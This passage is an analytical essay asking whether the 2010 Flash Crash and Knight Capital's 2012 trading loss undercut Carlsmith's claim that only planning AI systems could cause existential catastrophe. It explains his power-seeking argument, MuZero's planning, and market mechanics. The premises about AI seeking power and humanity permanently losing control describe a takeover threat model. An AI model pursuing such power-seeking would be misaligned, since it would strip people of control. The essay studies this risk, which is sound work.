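# Flash crashes, trading algorithms and the agentic planning criterion for dangerous AI

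## What is the agentic planning criterion, and what would a counterexample have to show?

The planning criterion holds that the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that could cause a catastrophe for humanity as a whole are the ones that plan. These systems use a model of the world to work out where different actions would lead, and they act on the result. A much-discussed version comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

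Financial markets seem to provide an exception. Computer programs do much of the trading on large exchanges, and some of them do little more than react to the latest prices. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within an afternoon. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about 460 million dollars in 45 minutes. If programs can do this much damage this quickly without planning, planning may be the wrong thing to watch for. That depends on what counts as planning and what sort of damage the criterion is about.

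Carlsmith writes about existential risk, the risk of an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build a certain type of AI system; (2) there are strong incentives to do so; (3) versions that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy; (4) some of the deployed systems seek power over people, with very large effects; (5) this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability that all six are true at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. Thorstad, a critic of the argument, calls this a leading formulation of it in *What power seeking theorems do not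 show*.

The first premise concerns systems with three properties. Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Strategic awareness means that the models it uses to plan represent, with reasonable accuracy, the consequences of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. The third property is agentic planning, which trading programs put in question.

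### Agentic planning

Carlsmith defines agentic planning as making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. He breaks this into two parts: the system has a model that represents how its actions cause outcomes, and it uses that model to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria. These criteria, which can be complicated, are the system's objectives.

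His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller buys a ticket, checks the departure time and gets up early to pack. Each step makes sense only because the traveller expects it to lead to something later. Anyone who knows the traveller's destination and beliefs about airports can predict most of these steps.

Carlsmith requires that a system do something "close enough" to (a) and (b) to justify predicting its behaviour as if it did them. This leaves open whether human brains literally do (a) and (b), which philosophers and psychologists dispute. It also means that an inspector who finds no routine labelled "search" in a program's code has not yet shown that the program is not a planner. A better check is to change the circumstances and see whether the program adapts as a planner would. If the airline cancels the flight, a traveller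 who is really planning will look for another flight or a train, and we can predict this from the planning description without listing the case in advance.

Carlsmith's definition also does not require a system to have an explicit formula for its objective, to plan all the time, or to plan in a way that outsiders can easily detect. It allows a planner to consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans. This matters for markets, where the system being examined might be one program or thousands of them together.

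Among machines, MuZero qualifies. This is a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, and Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, explain how it chooses a move. It has three learned functions:

- A representation function *h* turns the observations so far into an internal state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- A dynamics function *g* takes an internal state and a hypothetical move, and returns a predicted reward and the next internal state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
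- A prediction function *f* estimates, for any internal state, which moves look promising and how well things should go from there: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

Before acting, MuZero runs these functions along many imagined lines of play, 800 per search in the board games chess, Go and shogi and 50 in Atari video games. It then picks a move at random, with probabilities based on how often the search visited each option. The function *g* supplies part (a) of Carlsmith's definition and the search supplies part (b). Nobody gave MuZero the rules of the games, and its training requires only that the internal state be good for predicting rewards, values and moves, so the state need not resemble a board or a screen. A world model can therefore be quite minimal. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a model similarly broadly, as anything an agent can use to predict how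 its environment will respond to its actions.

Some things reliably bring about an outcome without planning for it. A thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees, and a forest fire keeps spreading around many obstacles. Carlsmith excludes both, along with bottlecaps, balls rolling downhill and robots that twitch at random, because none of them does anything close to using a model of the world to pursue the outcomes it causes. He prefers the word "planning" to looser talk of goals partly because people readily say that a thermostat is "trying" to warm the house, but hardly anyone would say it is planning to.

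Human reflexes fall on the same side of the line, or near it. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away before any thought about burns, and Carlsmith describes this as closer to a basic "if-then" in the nervous system than to an executed plan. But he adds that all complex thought consists, at bottom, of many simple steps, so a behaviour built out of if-thens may still resemble planning a trip. Whether a trading program plans therefore depends on whether its conditions add up to a comparison of possible futures. Pointing out that its code is a list of conditions is not enough to show that it doesn't plan, since the code of a chess program is too.

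It is sometimes hard to tell whether a system meets the criterion. AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, plays the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a match involves thousands of actions over roughly ten minutes. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked human players. Its central component is a policy, a neural network that takes in everything observed since the start of the game and outputs an action. AlphaStar carries out what look from the outside like long, flexible strategies, but knowing that the policy maps observations to actions is not enough to tell whether anything inside it represents the long-term consequences of those actions. Carlsmith calls this an open question.

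MuZero itself raises the same difficulty. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the fully trained program on Atari with a single simulation per move, which amounts to using the network's first choice without search, and it still played well. They suggest that by the end of training the network had internalised the benefits of search. (In Go, where precise calculation matters more, extra search brought much larger gains.) So a system can learn to act well through planning during training and then act without lookahead, that is, without working out the later consequences of its possible actions before choosing one. Sutton and Barto define planning as any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy, which would cover the training whether or not the finished program looks ahead. Carlsmith's definition instead concerns what drives the system's own choices when it acts. The difference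 will matter for any trading rule that a person designed by thinking ahead but a program follows without doing so.

Being able to write a plan is not enough either. In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith distinguishes the ability to search over plans, choose between them and execute them from behaviour that this process actually drives. A language model (a program trained on text to produce more text) may write a decent business plan on request without having chosen its words by predicting their effects and preferring those effects to others.

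### Reactive policies

Agentic planning contrasts with a reactive policy, which maps current or very recent observations to an action without comparing the future results of different actions. A trading rule of this kind can be written in three lines.

1. Read the latest price.
2. If it is at least 50 cents below the price one minute ago, sell 100 shares.
3. Go back to line 1.

The rule has an effect, and its author presumably had a purpose, perhaps to limit losses in a falling market. But the program never estimates what will happen after the sale. It does not compare selling 100 shares now with selling ten a minute, or with waiting. A planner given the same job would do something like this: list the options, forecast the price under each, estimate the money each would bring in, and take the best. In symbols, the reactive program computes a = π(o), where *o* is the recent observation and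 π is the fixed rule. The planner computes the action *a* that maximises the expected value of U(outcome), given a model of how *a* changes the outcome. (Carlsmith does not insist on this exact maximisation; it is just the cleanest way to write down the contrast.)

Memory alone does not turn a reactive program into a planner. The rule above already stores a price for a minute. A more elaborate rule might estimate how volatile the market has been today, or track the likely number of other sellers, and use that in line 2. It would then have a fuller picture of the present, and even some of what part (a) requires, but it would still act on that picture directly, whereas a planner first compares the consequences of different actions. AlphaStar, whose input goes back to the start of the match and whose inner workings are unclear, doesn't fit clearly into either category.

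### What a counterexample needs

The planning criterion is that any AI system that could cause the relevant sort of catastrophe is a planner. It does not imply that every planner is dangerous. MuZero plans but is not dangerous, and on Carlsmith's account a system also needs advanced capability and strategic awareness before it becomes a concern. A counterexample would have to show a system that does not plan causing harm of the kind the criterion covers.

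A crash could meet one requirement and fail the other. If the trading programs turned out to forecast the effects of their own orders and choose between orders on that basis, a crash they caused would be another example of harm from planners, however simple the plans, and the criterion would survive. If the programs did no more forecasting than the three-line rule but the harm was of some other sort, the crash would still be serious, but it would not be a counterexample. It is not obvious what sort of harm is relevant, since Carlsmith grants that AI systems can do damage by other routes. The answer could depend on the size of the loss, whether anyone can reverse it, or how it comes about.

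People and programs trade in the same market, and some of the people certainly plan. If a human decision was the main cause of a crash and the programs merely passed on its effects, the crash would be weaker evidence about reactive systems than it first appears. Showing that each program was reactive would also not quite show that the whole market was, because a planner can consist of parts that do not plan. This possibility seems remote for a crash, in which the joint result served nobody's objective, but a careful argument has to address it.

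### How an electronic market works

An order is an instruction to buy or sell. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, such as an order to buy 50 shares and pay no more than 100.00 dollars each. A market order sets no price and trades immediately with whatever is available. Limit orders that have no match yet wait in the order book, the exchange's list of unfilled orders. Here is an invented order book for a single company's shares.

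| Offers to buy: price | Shares wanted | Offers to sell: price | Shares on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100.00 | 50 | 100.25 | 45 |
| 99.75 | 40 | 100.50 | 40 |
| 99.50 | 30 | 100.75 | 35 |
| 99.25 | 20 | 101.00 | 20 |

Depth is the quantity waiting at each price, or near the current one. A market order to sell 100 shares would take all 50 at 100.00, all 40 at 99.75 and ten of the 30 at 99.50. The seller would receive 99.85 on average, and the best remaining offer to buy would be 99.50. If the book had half the depth, the buyers at all four prices together would want only 70 shares, so the same order would fill all their orders and leave 30 shares unsold. The thinner book has less liquidity, which is how much can be traded at once without moving the price much. Liquidity depends on who is willing to trade at that moment, so it can vanish without any shares being sold if buyers cancel their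 orders.

The three-line rule does poorly here. If the price was 100.00 a minute ago and is now 99.50, the program sells 100 shares, whatever the state of the order book. That sale may push the price down by another 50 cents or more, which can trigger line 2 again. The program does not represent the link between its selling and the falling price. A planner with even a crude model of the order book would have taken that link into account.

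A market maker is a trader who offers to buy and to sell at the same time and earns the difference. In the table, a market maker who buys at 100.00 and sells at 100.25 makes 25 cents a share. Market makers provide much of a market's liquidity. When many people are selling, they risk being left with shares that are losing value, so they usually protect themselves by offering lower prices, smaller quantities or nothing at all. A high-frequency trader is a firm or account that trades by computer very often and holds each position briefly, sometimes for less than a second. Many high-frequency traders work as market makers, but the term refers to the speed of their trading rather than their role in the market.

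Futures contracts, which are agreements to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a set later date, also trade this way. Stock-index futures are based on an index, an average of the prices of many shares, and on the final date the two sides settle the difference between the agreed price and the index in cash. An investor who fears a general fall can sell index futures in one transaction instead of selling hundreds of separate shares. Futures and shares have separate order books, but their prices stay close because traders who notice a gap buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Heavy selling of futures can therefore push down share prices within moments.

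A stop-loss order is a standing instruction to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. Investors use it to limit their losses while they are not watching the market. It is about the simplest reactive policy, and ordinary people used it long before computers traded. Suppose an investor has a stop-loss at 99.50 for 30 shares when the sale of 100 shares hits the fuller book above. The last of those 100 shares trades at 99.50, which triggers the stop-loss. The investor's order sells 20 shares to the remaining buyers at 99.50 and ten at 99.25, which triggers any stop-loss waiting at 99.25.

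## What happened in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, and what caused it?

The Flash Crash began in the market for the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract that tracks the share prices of 500 large US companies, and spread to thousands of stocks. The E-mini trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and on 6 May 2010 one contract covered about $55,000 worth of shares. No firm is required to act as a market maker in the E-mini, so firms that do can stop at any time.

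Two US regulators investigated the crash together: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their staffs' report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, came out that September and is still the main source for the order of events. Its times are Eastern, an hour ahead of the exchange's clocks in Chicago.

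### The fall in the futures market

Investors were nervous well before the crash, mainly because of the debt crisis in Europe. Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC, described the day to senators two weeks later at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, published as *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010). A key measure of volatility had risen 61 per cent from the day before, and investors were moving money into US government bonds and gold. By early afternoon the main share indices were down more than 4 per cent. The value of buy orders in the E-mini order book also fell, from nearly 6 billion dollars in the morning to about 2.65 billion by 2:30.

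At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The seller was Waddell & Reed, an old and conventional fund manager in Kansas, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. It owned shares and wanted a hedge, a position that would gain value if share prices fell. It used an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them to market over time. This one aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, so if 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 4,500 in the next. It did this "without regard to price or time", with no lowest acceptable price and no minimum period over which to spread the sales.

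For about nine minutes, buyers absorbed the selling. Some were high-frequency traders, and some were investors who wanted to keep the contracts. Others were arbitrageurs, whose trading keeps futures and share prices close. They bought E-minis and at the same time sold individual shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the same 500 companies. Their trades spread the selling pressure from futures to the stock market.

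The high-frequency traders had built up about 3,300 contracts that they did not intend to hold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them aggressively, meaning they accepted offers to buy already in the order book rather than waiting for new buyers. The E-mini fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes. Volume jumped, so the fund's program, which measured only volume, sold faster.

Much of the heavy volume came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts back and forth, so it was not the sign of plentiful willing buyers that heavy volume usually is. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, while the price fell another 1.7 per cent. By 2:45:28 the offers to buy in the order book totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the depth at the start of the day. The fund's program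 had sold about 35,000 contracts by then and had another 40,000 left to sell.

### The five-second pause

At that moment an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes how it works. Stop Logic guards against one kind of cascade, in which stop-loss orders automatically trigger further stop-loss orders and enlarge the first disturbance. If such a cascade would move the E-mini more than six index points, a little over half a per cent, the exchange's computers stop matching orders. During the pause traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The exchange then holds an auction to find a new price, as it does at the start of each day.

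Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop. The regulators' staff concluded that the pause had eased the selling and given buyers time to come in. The timing supports this, but a single case can't rule out that prices would have turned at about that point anyway, since they were already low enough to attract bargain hunters.

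The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, so it sold more contracts while the price was rising than while the price was falling.

### The collapse in individual shares

Some shares and exchange-traded funds kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Sell orders kept arriving, including many stop-loss orders from ordinary investors, but there were few buyers. Market orders for some shares could be filled only at stub quotes, the absurd prices that market makers post when they have to quote something but do not want to trade. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, worth about 40 dollars earlier that afternoon, briefly sold for one cent. A few other shares traded at 100,000 dollars, because market makers also post stub quotes for selling.

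More than 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 went for within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades in those twenty minutes, across more than 300 different shares and funds, were at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. By about 3:00 most shares were trading at sensible prices again. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* noted that the exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous. Senator Jim Bunning objected at the hearing that the cancellations rescued people from their own choice to use market orders.

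### What people decided and what programs did

The fund's managers started the sequence when they decided to sell. They could have carried out the sale by asking a dealer to find a buyer for the whole amount, entering the orders by hand, or using a program that took price and time into account. They knew about these options. Within the previous twelve months, the same company had sold at least as many E-minis in a single day, using a mixture of manual trading and several algorithms that responded to price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took more than five hours, while the whole sale on 6 May took about twenty minutes. A person chose the simpler rule when the market was already under strain, and the rule then determined how fast the contracts were sold.

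Computers made most of the decisions between 2:41 and 2:45. High-frequency traders' programs bought and sold many times a second. The final drop of 1.7 per cent took about 15 seconds, which is hardly long enough for a person to check whether the prices on the screen are real. Some people did act before the pause. Gensler told the Senate Banking Committee that several large traders had begun to limit their participation in the E-mini market by just before 2:45. It is unclear from his testimony how many of them acted by hand and how many had programs that withdrew automatically.

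In the stock market the order was often reversed, with automatic responses coming before human ones. Many firms that normally provided liquidity had set their systems to pause if prices moved too far, and the systems did so at about 2:45. Traders and risk managers then had to decide whether to switch them back on. They told the regulators' staff they had worried that the prices might be a data error, or that the exchanges might cancel trades afterwards and leave a firm with one half of a deal. Some feared there had been a disaster they had not yet heard about. Some firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number left the market. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could follow only a few shares.

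So people contributed a good deal to the worst share prices. They were thinking ahead, sometimes by several steps, and each had a sound reason to stay out, but their caution left almost nobody to buy what investors were selling. The futures crash depended much less on this kind of deliberation, and it had happened before most of these managers had to decide.

### How much was the large order to blame?

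The regulators' staff put the fund's order at the start of the sequence but did not present it as the only cause. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news, shrinking liquidity and the links between markets. Press coverage was often simpler, and the fund's order became the usual explanation.

CME Group, which owns the exchange, immediately rejected that explanation. It said that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the E-minis traded that day, and that the program had sent small orders in proportion to volume and sold more than half of the contracts during the recovery. CME had an interest in defending its market, but its figures are hard to dismiss. If selling at 9 per cent of volume were enough to make the price fall, the price should also have fallen after 2:45:33.

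But an order's share of the day's volume is a poor measure of the strain it puts on a market. High-frequency traders who buy a contract and sell it a second later add to volume twice, but they hold the contract only briefly. The amount that other investors were prepared to buy and keep matters more. Between 2:32 and 2:45, sellers building lasting positions sold about 30,000 more contracts than the corresponding buyers bought. The fund's program alone sold about 35,000 in that time. Without it, there would have been little or no gap if everyone else had behaved the same way, though they might not have.

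Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the program only placed limit orders and waited for buyers, and never submitted orders that would trade immediately. If so, the program could hardly have driven the price down by using up the offers to buy, and somebody else must have done so. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two economists who studied the program's trading, found that half of its sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders, which trade immediately. This contradicts Nanex's strongest claim, but it also shows that the program sold less aggressively than the phrase "without regard to price" suggests.

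### What the high-frequency traders did

Many people suspected high-frequency traders of causing the crash, by selling heavily or by suddenly changing their behaviour. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with the exchange's confidential records, which identify the account on each side of every E-mini trade. They compared 6 May with the three days before it. More than 15,000 accounts traded in that period.

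They first had to decide which accounts were acting as go-betweens, buying and selling all day while keeping very little. An account qualified if it met three conditions on 3, 4 and 5 May:

- It traded at least ten contracts on one of the days.
- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5 per cent of the volume it had traded.
- Its position during the day stayed close to its closing position, with a typical deviation of no more than 0.5 per cent of its volume.

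They called the 16 most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest, nearly 200 on an average day, Market Makers. Each account kept its label however it traded on 6 May. This strengthens the design, because a firm could not leave its group by dumping its contracts in the crash.

The 16 accounts did about 34 per cent of all E-mini trading on an ordinary day and about 29 per cent on 6 May. But they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them on any of the four days, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500, so together the two groups could take on only a small part of an order for 75,000. Economists call this limited risk-bearing capacity. An intermediary that already holds as much as it can safely carry will buy more only at a much lower price, so a large enough sale can cause a crash even without bad news.

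Next came the question of whether the traders changed their behaviour. Kirilenko and colleagues used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity varies with others. For each second *t* they related the change in a group's holdings, Δyₜ, to its earlier holdings and to price changes over the latest 21 seconds:

Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + Σ βᵢΔpₜ₋ᵢ + εₜ

Here Δp is the price change in ticks (a tick is the smallest possible price change), the sum runs from i = 0 to 20, and ε is the part the equation does not explain. They then let every coefficient take a different value between 2:32:00 and 2:45:28, while the price was falling. If the high-frequency traders had changed how they traded, these values should have differed from the normal ones.

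The high-frequency traders' pattern hardly changed. Only one of the 24 coefficients, for the price change four seconds earlier, was significantly different, which is about what one would expect by chance. A joint test of all the coefficients also gave little sign of a change, whereas the same test showed a clear change for the Market Makers. The 2,000 contracts that the high-frequency traders sold shortly before the pause therefore fit how they usually managed their holdings.

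High-frequency traders may still have made the crash worse. In normal conditions they tended to buy in the same second that prices rose and sell in the same second that they fell, while Market Makers tended to do the opposite. They also sold just before prices dropped. When the best offer to buy was about to disappear, high-frequency traders made 55 per cent of the aggressive sales among the last 100 contracts, compared with 34 per cent of aggressive sales in general. Once the price had dropped, their share fell to 15 per cent. They traded in much the same way on 6 May. Other buyers normally refill the order book soon after such sales, but few were left to do so that day, so behaviour that was normally harmless could deepen the fall.

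The study's records include completed trades but not cancelled orders, so they cannot show whether the 16 firms withdrew their offers to buy as the market fell. The study also estimates a single pattern for the whole fall of thirteen and a half minutes, which might hide a brief change in the last few seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues make no claim about cause, since prices and traders' holdings affect each other. Their work also doesn't independently confirm the regulators' account of the futures market, because the regulators' staff drew partly on an early version of the study.

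### Broken arbitrage

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer a different reason why the E-mini ran out of buyers. Arbitrageurs normally trade between the E-mini and SPY, so someone who buys SPY in effect helps absorb sales of E-minis. They argue that this link broke down in the Flash Crash, so the fund could sell only to buyers in the E-mini market and received much worse prices.

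This is compatible with the arbitrageurs having spread the selling to shares for the first several minutes, then pulled back once prices were moving too fast to be sure of completing both halves of a trade. The depth figures are also consistent with this. At 2:45:28 the E-mini had less than 1 per cent of its morning offers to buy, while SPY still had about 25 per cent. However, Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", and a gap between two markets could result from panic as well as cause it. They also think the link could serve as a warning sign, which Yueshen compares to the weak early waves of an earthquake in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*.

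If they are right, the size of the order mattered less than where the buyers were. Selling the same 75,000 contracts might have caused only a modest fall if the markets had stayed connected.

### Toxic order flow

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara proposed in 2011 that order flow had been growing more toxic for hours before the crash. Order flow is toxic when market makers often lose money because the people they trade with know something they don't. One sign of this is that nearly everyone wants to trade in the same direction. Market makers who notice will trade less or leave the market.

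Their measure, called VPIN, divides trading into equal blocks of volume rather than equal periods of time. If each block contains *V* contracts, of which buyers initiated *B* and sellers *S*, then over the last *n* blocks

VPIN = (1/n) Σ |B − S| / V.

The measure runs from 0 for balanced trading to 1 for completely one-sided trading. A block of 1,000 contracts with 700 on one side and 300 on the other contributes 0.4. Easley and his colleagues found abnormally high values in the hours before the crash. On this view, market makers were already preparing to leave the market when the fund's order arrived.

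Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in 2014. They calculated that VPIN reached its record high after the crash, and that it predicted later volatility poorly once they controlled for trading volume. Because VPIN depends on volume and on a rule for guessing who initiated each trade, heavy trading can raise it even when no trader is better informed than the rest. Easley and his colleagues replied that Andersen and Bondarenko had calculated VPIN differently. The dispute leaves VPIN's value as a warning signal in doubt, but the order book shows directly that liquidity was poor before 2:32.

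### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, US authorities accused a British trader named Navinder Sarao of contributing to the crash. Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. The authorities charged him with spoofing, which means placing orders that one plans to cancel, in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. His program placed large sell orders a few steps above the current price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they almost never traded. Other traders saw what looked like many sellers and lowered their prices, and Sarao could profit from the dip.

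According to the CFTC, he ran this program for more than two hours on 6 May, with false orders worth about $170 million to $200 million. At times they made up over a fifth of all sell orders in the E-mini book. The agency said this contributed to an imbalance in the book that was one of the conditions that led to the crash.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention, on top of the four months he had already spent in jail. His plea established that he had deceived the market over several years, but not that he had caused the Flash Crash or made it worse. Prosecutors did not have to prove that claim to convict him, and no court tested it because there was no trial. The spoofing conviction cannot relate to 6 May 2010, because Congress did not make spoofing a specific offence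 until that July.

Sarao's effect was probably small. He switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. If his false orders had been holding the price down, removing them should have helped it. He had also used similar methods on many other days without causing a crash, and his orders were far smaller than the fund's, which were real sales. But a misleading order book could have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon, and some of them might not have returned by 2:41. Gensler had described a book with far too many sell orders long before anyone accused Sarao. Sarao may have contributed to the crash, but no one has shown how many contracts or how much of the fall his influence accounts for.

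### What is agreed and what is not

Nobody seriously disputes the basic sequence of a nervous market, a large and fast sale, a shortage of buyers, and a rebound soon after the pause. There is also no good evidence of an accident such as a mistyped order. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, told the Senate Banking Committee that investigators had found no sign of one, or of hacking or terrorism, though at that early stage she could not rule them out. Bunning said at the same hearing that the markets appeared to have worked as intended under the rules then in force, and later evidence largely supports him. The fund's program sold at the rate its users had set, the high-frequency traders kept their holdings small, and the firms' safety systems paused trading when prices moved too far. The crash was therefore an interaction failure, which is harm that arises from how several systems respond to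 one another even though each may work as designed.

The disagreement is over how much each factor mattered. The fund's own earlier sale, the closest comparison, was at least as large and caused no crash, which suggests that size alone was not enough. But that sale was slower, used different programs and took place on a different day, so it cannot separate the effect of the 9 per cent rule from that of the thin order book or the broken arbitrage. Separating them would require knowing how other traders would have acted if the fund had set a minimum price, which cannot be learned from records of their actual trades.

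People played a substantial part in the Flash Crash, which weakens any claim that programs caused it by themselves. Some people decided to sell and chose a crude rule for doing it, and others decided to stay out of the stock market when buyers were most needed. But none of them chose a fall of more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, and that fall cost the fund money because it had to sell thousands of contracts at the bottom. The futures crash was so fast and deep because of the way automated orders interacted in a market with very few buyers.

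## How did Knight Capital lose 460 million dollars in 45 minutes?

Knight Capital lost the money because old software on its servers kept trading to fill customers' orders that were already complete. The firm was one of the largest traders of US shares, handling about 10 per cent of all trading in listed companies in 2011 and 2012, for itself and for customers. On the morning of 1 August 2012, 212 small orders from ordinary investors led its computers to trade 397 million shares.

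The main source for what went wrong is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the regulator's case against the firm. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### An old function and a reused flag

The fault was in an order router called SMARS. A router takes an order from elsewhere in a firm's systems and determines how to split it and where to send the pieces. The SEC calls the original a "parent" order and the pieces "child" orders. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and one exchange has only 300 on offer, the router might send a child order for 300 there and send child orders for the rest to other exchanges.

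SMARS contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The SEC does not say what Power Peg was for. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an online account that its writer describes as second- or third-hand, it helped market makers by renewing an order at the same price each time somebody filled it. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) calls it a test module.

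When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the function once the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code so that another application could use it. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards. It could still be started but would no longer stop when an order was full, which did no harm as long as nothing started it.

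In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange prepared a new programme for small investors' orders, partly to take business away from Knight, according to *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (Gandel, 2012). The SEC approved the programme on 3 July, and it was due to open on 1 August. Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. Each order carried a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight reused this flag to mark the orders that needed the new code. It planned to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would start the new code instead.

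SMARS ran on eight servers, and Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of them, so "yes" still activated Power Peg on that server. No one else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. *Software is infrastructure* and *The Knight Capital Disaster* both blame an installation script that failed without reporting an error, but the SEC does not mention this.

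The failure required all of these steps. If Knight had chosen a new flag, for example, the missed server would probably still have mishandled some orders, but it would not have run Power Peg.

### The loop that could not stop

The SEC did not publish Knight's code, but a simplified version shows the problem. Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares and the router buys them 100 at a time. With a working counter, the function does something like this:

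```
filled = 0
while filled < 1000:
    send a child order for 100 shares
    filled = filled + shares just bought
```

After the change in 2005, the loop no longer updated the count:

```
filled = 0
while filled < 1000:
    send a child order for 100 shares
```

If every child order finds a seller, the two versions run as follows.

| Child orders filled | Shares bought | Count with the counter | Count without it |
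|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 9 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 (stops) | 0 |
| 11 | 1,100 | – | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | – | 0 |

Each time, the broken version compares 0 with 1,000 and sends another order. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

In about 45 minutes, the 212 parent orders produced over 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks. That is nearly 19,000 executions and 1.9 million shares for each parent order. The average execution was unremarkable, at only about 100 shares, but there were about 1,500 executions a second, or seven a second for each parent order. At that rate, an order for 1,000 shares would have been filled within two seconds, and the router would have kept buying shares beyond the order for the rest of the 45 minutes.

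### How the unwanted trades lost money

A firm that buys too many shares still owns them, so it does not necessarily lose much. Knight ended up with about 3.5 billion dollars' worth of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74 companies it had a short position of about 3.15 billion dollars, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. The two amounts nearly balanced, so a rise or fall in the whole market would have had little effect on the firm.

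Most of the loss probably came from Knight's own effect on prices. In 75 of the stocks, Knight made up more than 20 per cent of trading while the price moved by more than 5 per cent. In 37 of those, it made up more than half of trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012) reported that shares in Wizzard Software rose above $14, after closing at $3.50 the night before. A buyer who pushes a price up pays more and more for each share, then has to sell after the buying has stopped and the price has dropped back. The same thing happens in reverse to a seller who pushes a price down.

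A loss of 460 million dollars in 45 minutes works out to just over 10 million dollars a minute. This is only an average, because Knight did not know its final loss until it had closed the positions. The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012) quotes Knight's statement from the next day, which said that it had closed them and lost about 440 million dollars. WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* reports that the later figure of 461.1 million consists of 457.6 million in trading losses plus related costs.

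Much of this money went to whoever was on the other side of Knight's trades. Some other investors trading the same stocks got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. Knight said the erroneous orders had not harmed its clients.

The loss nearly destroyed Knight. It was larger than the firm's revenue for the previous quarter, which was 289 million dollars according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). Knight's shares fell 32 per cent on the day and another 63 per cent the day after. On 6 August the firm raised 400 million dollars by issuing new shares, on terms that were costly for its existing shareholders. Knight merged with a rival, GETCO, the following July.

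### Why people did not stop it sooner

The first warnings came at about 8:01, when one of Knight's systems began sending staff automatic e-mails about some customers' orders for the early session before normal trading. The e-mails named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Staff had received 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who did would have needed to recognise the name of a function that the firm had abandoned nine years before.

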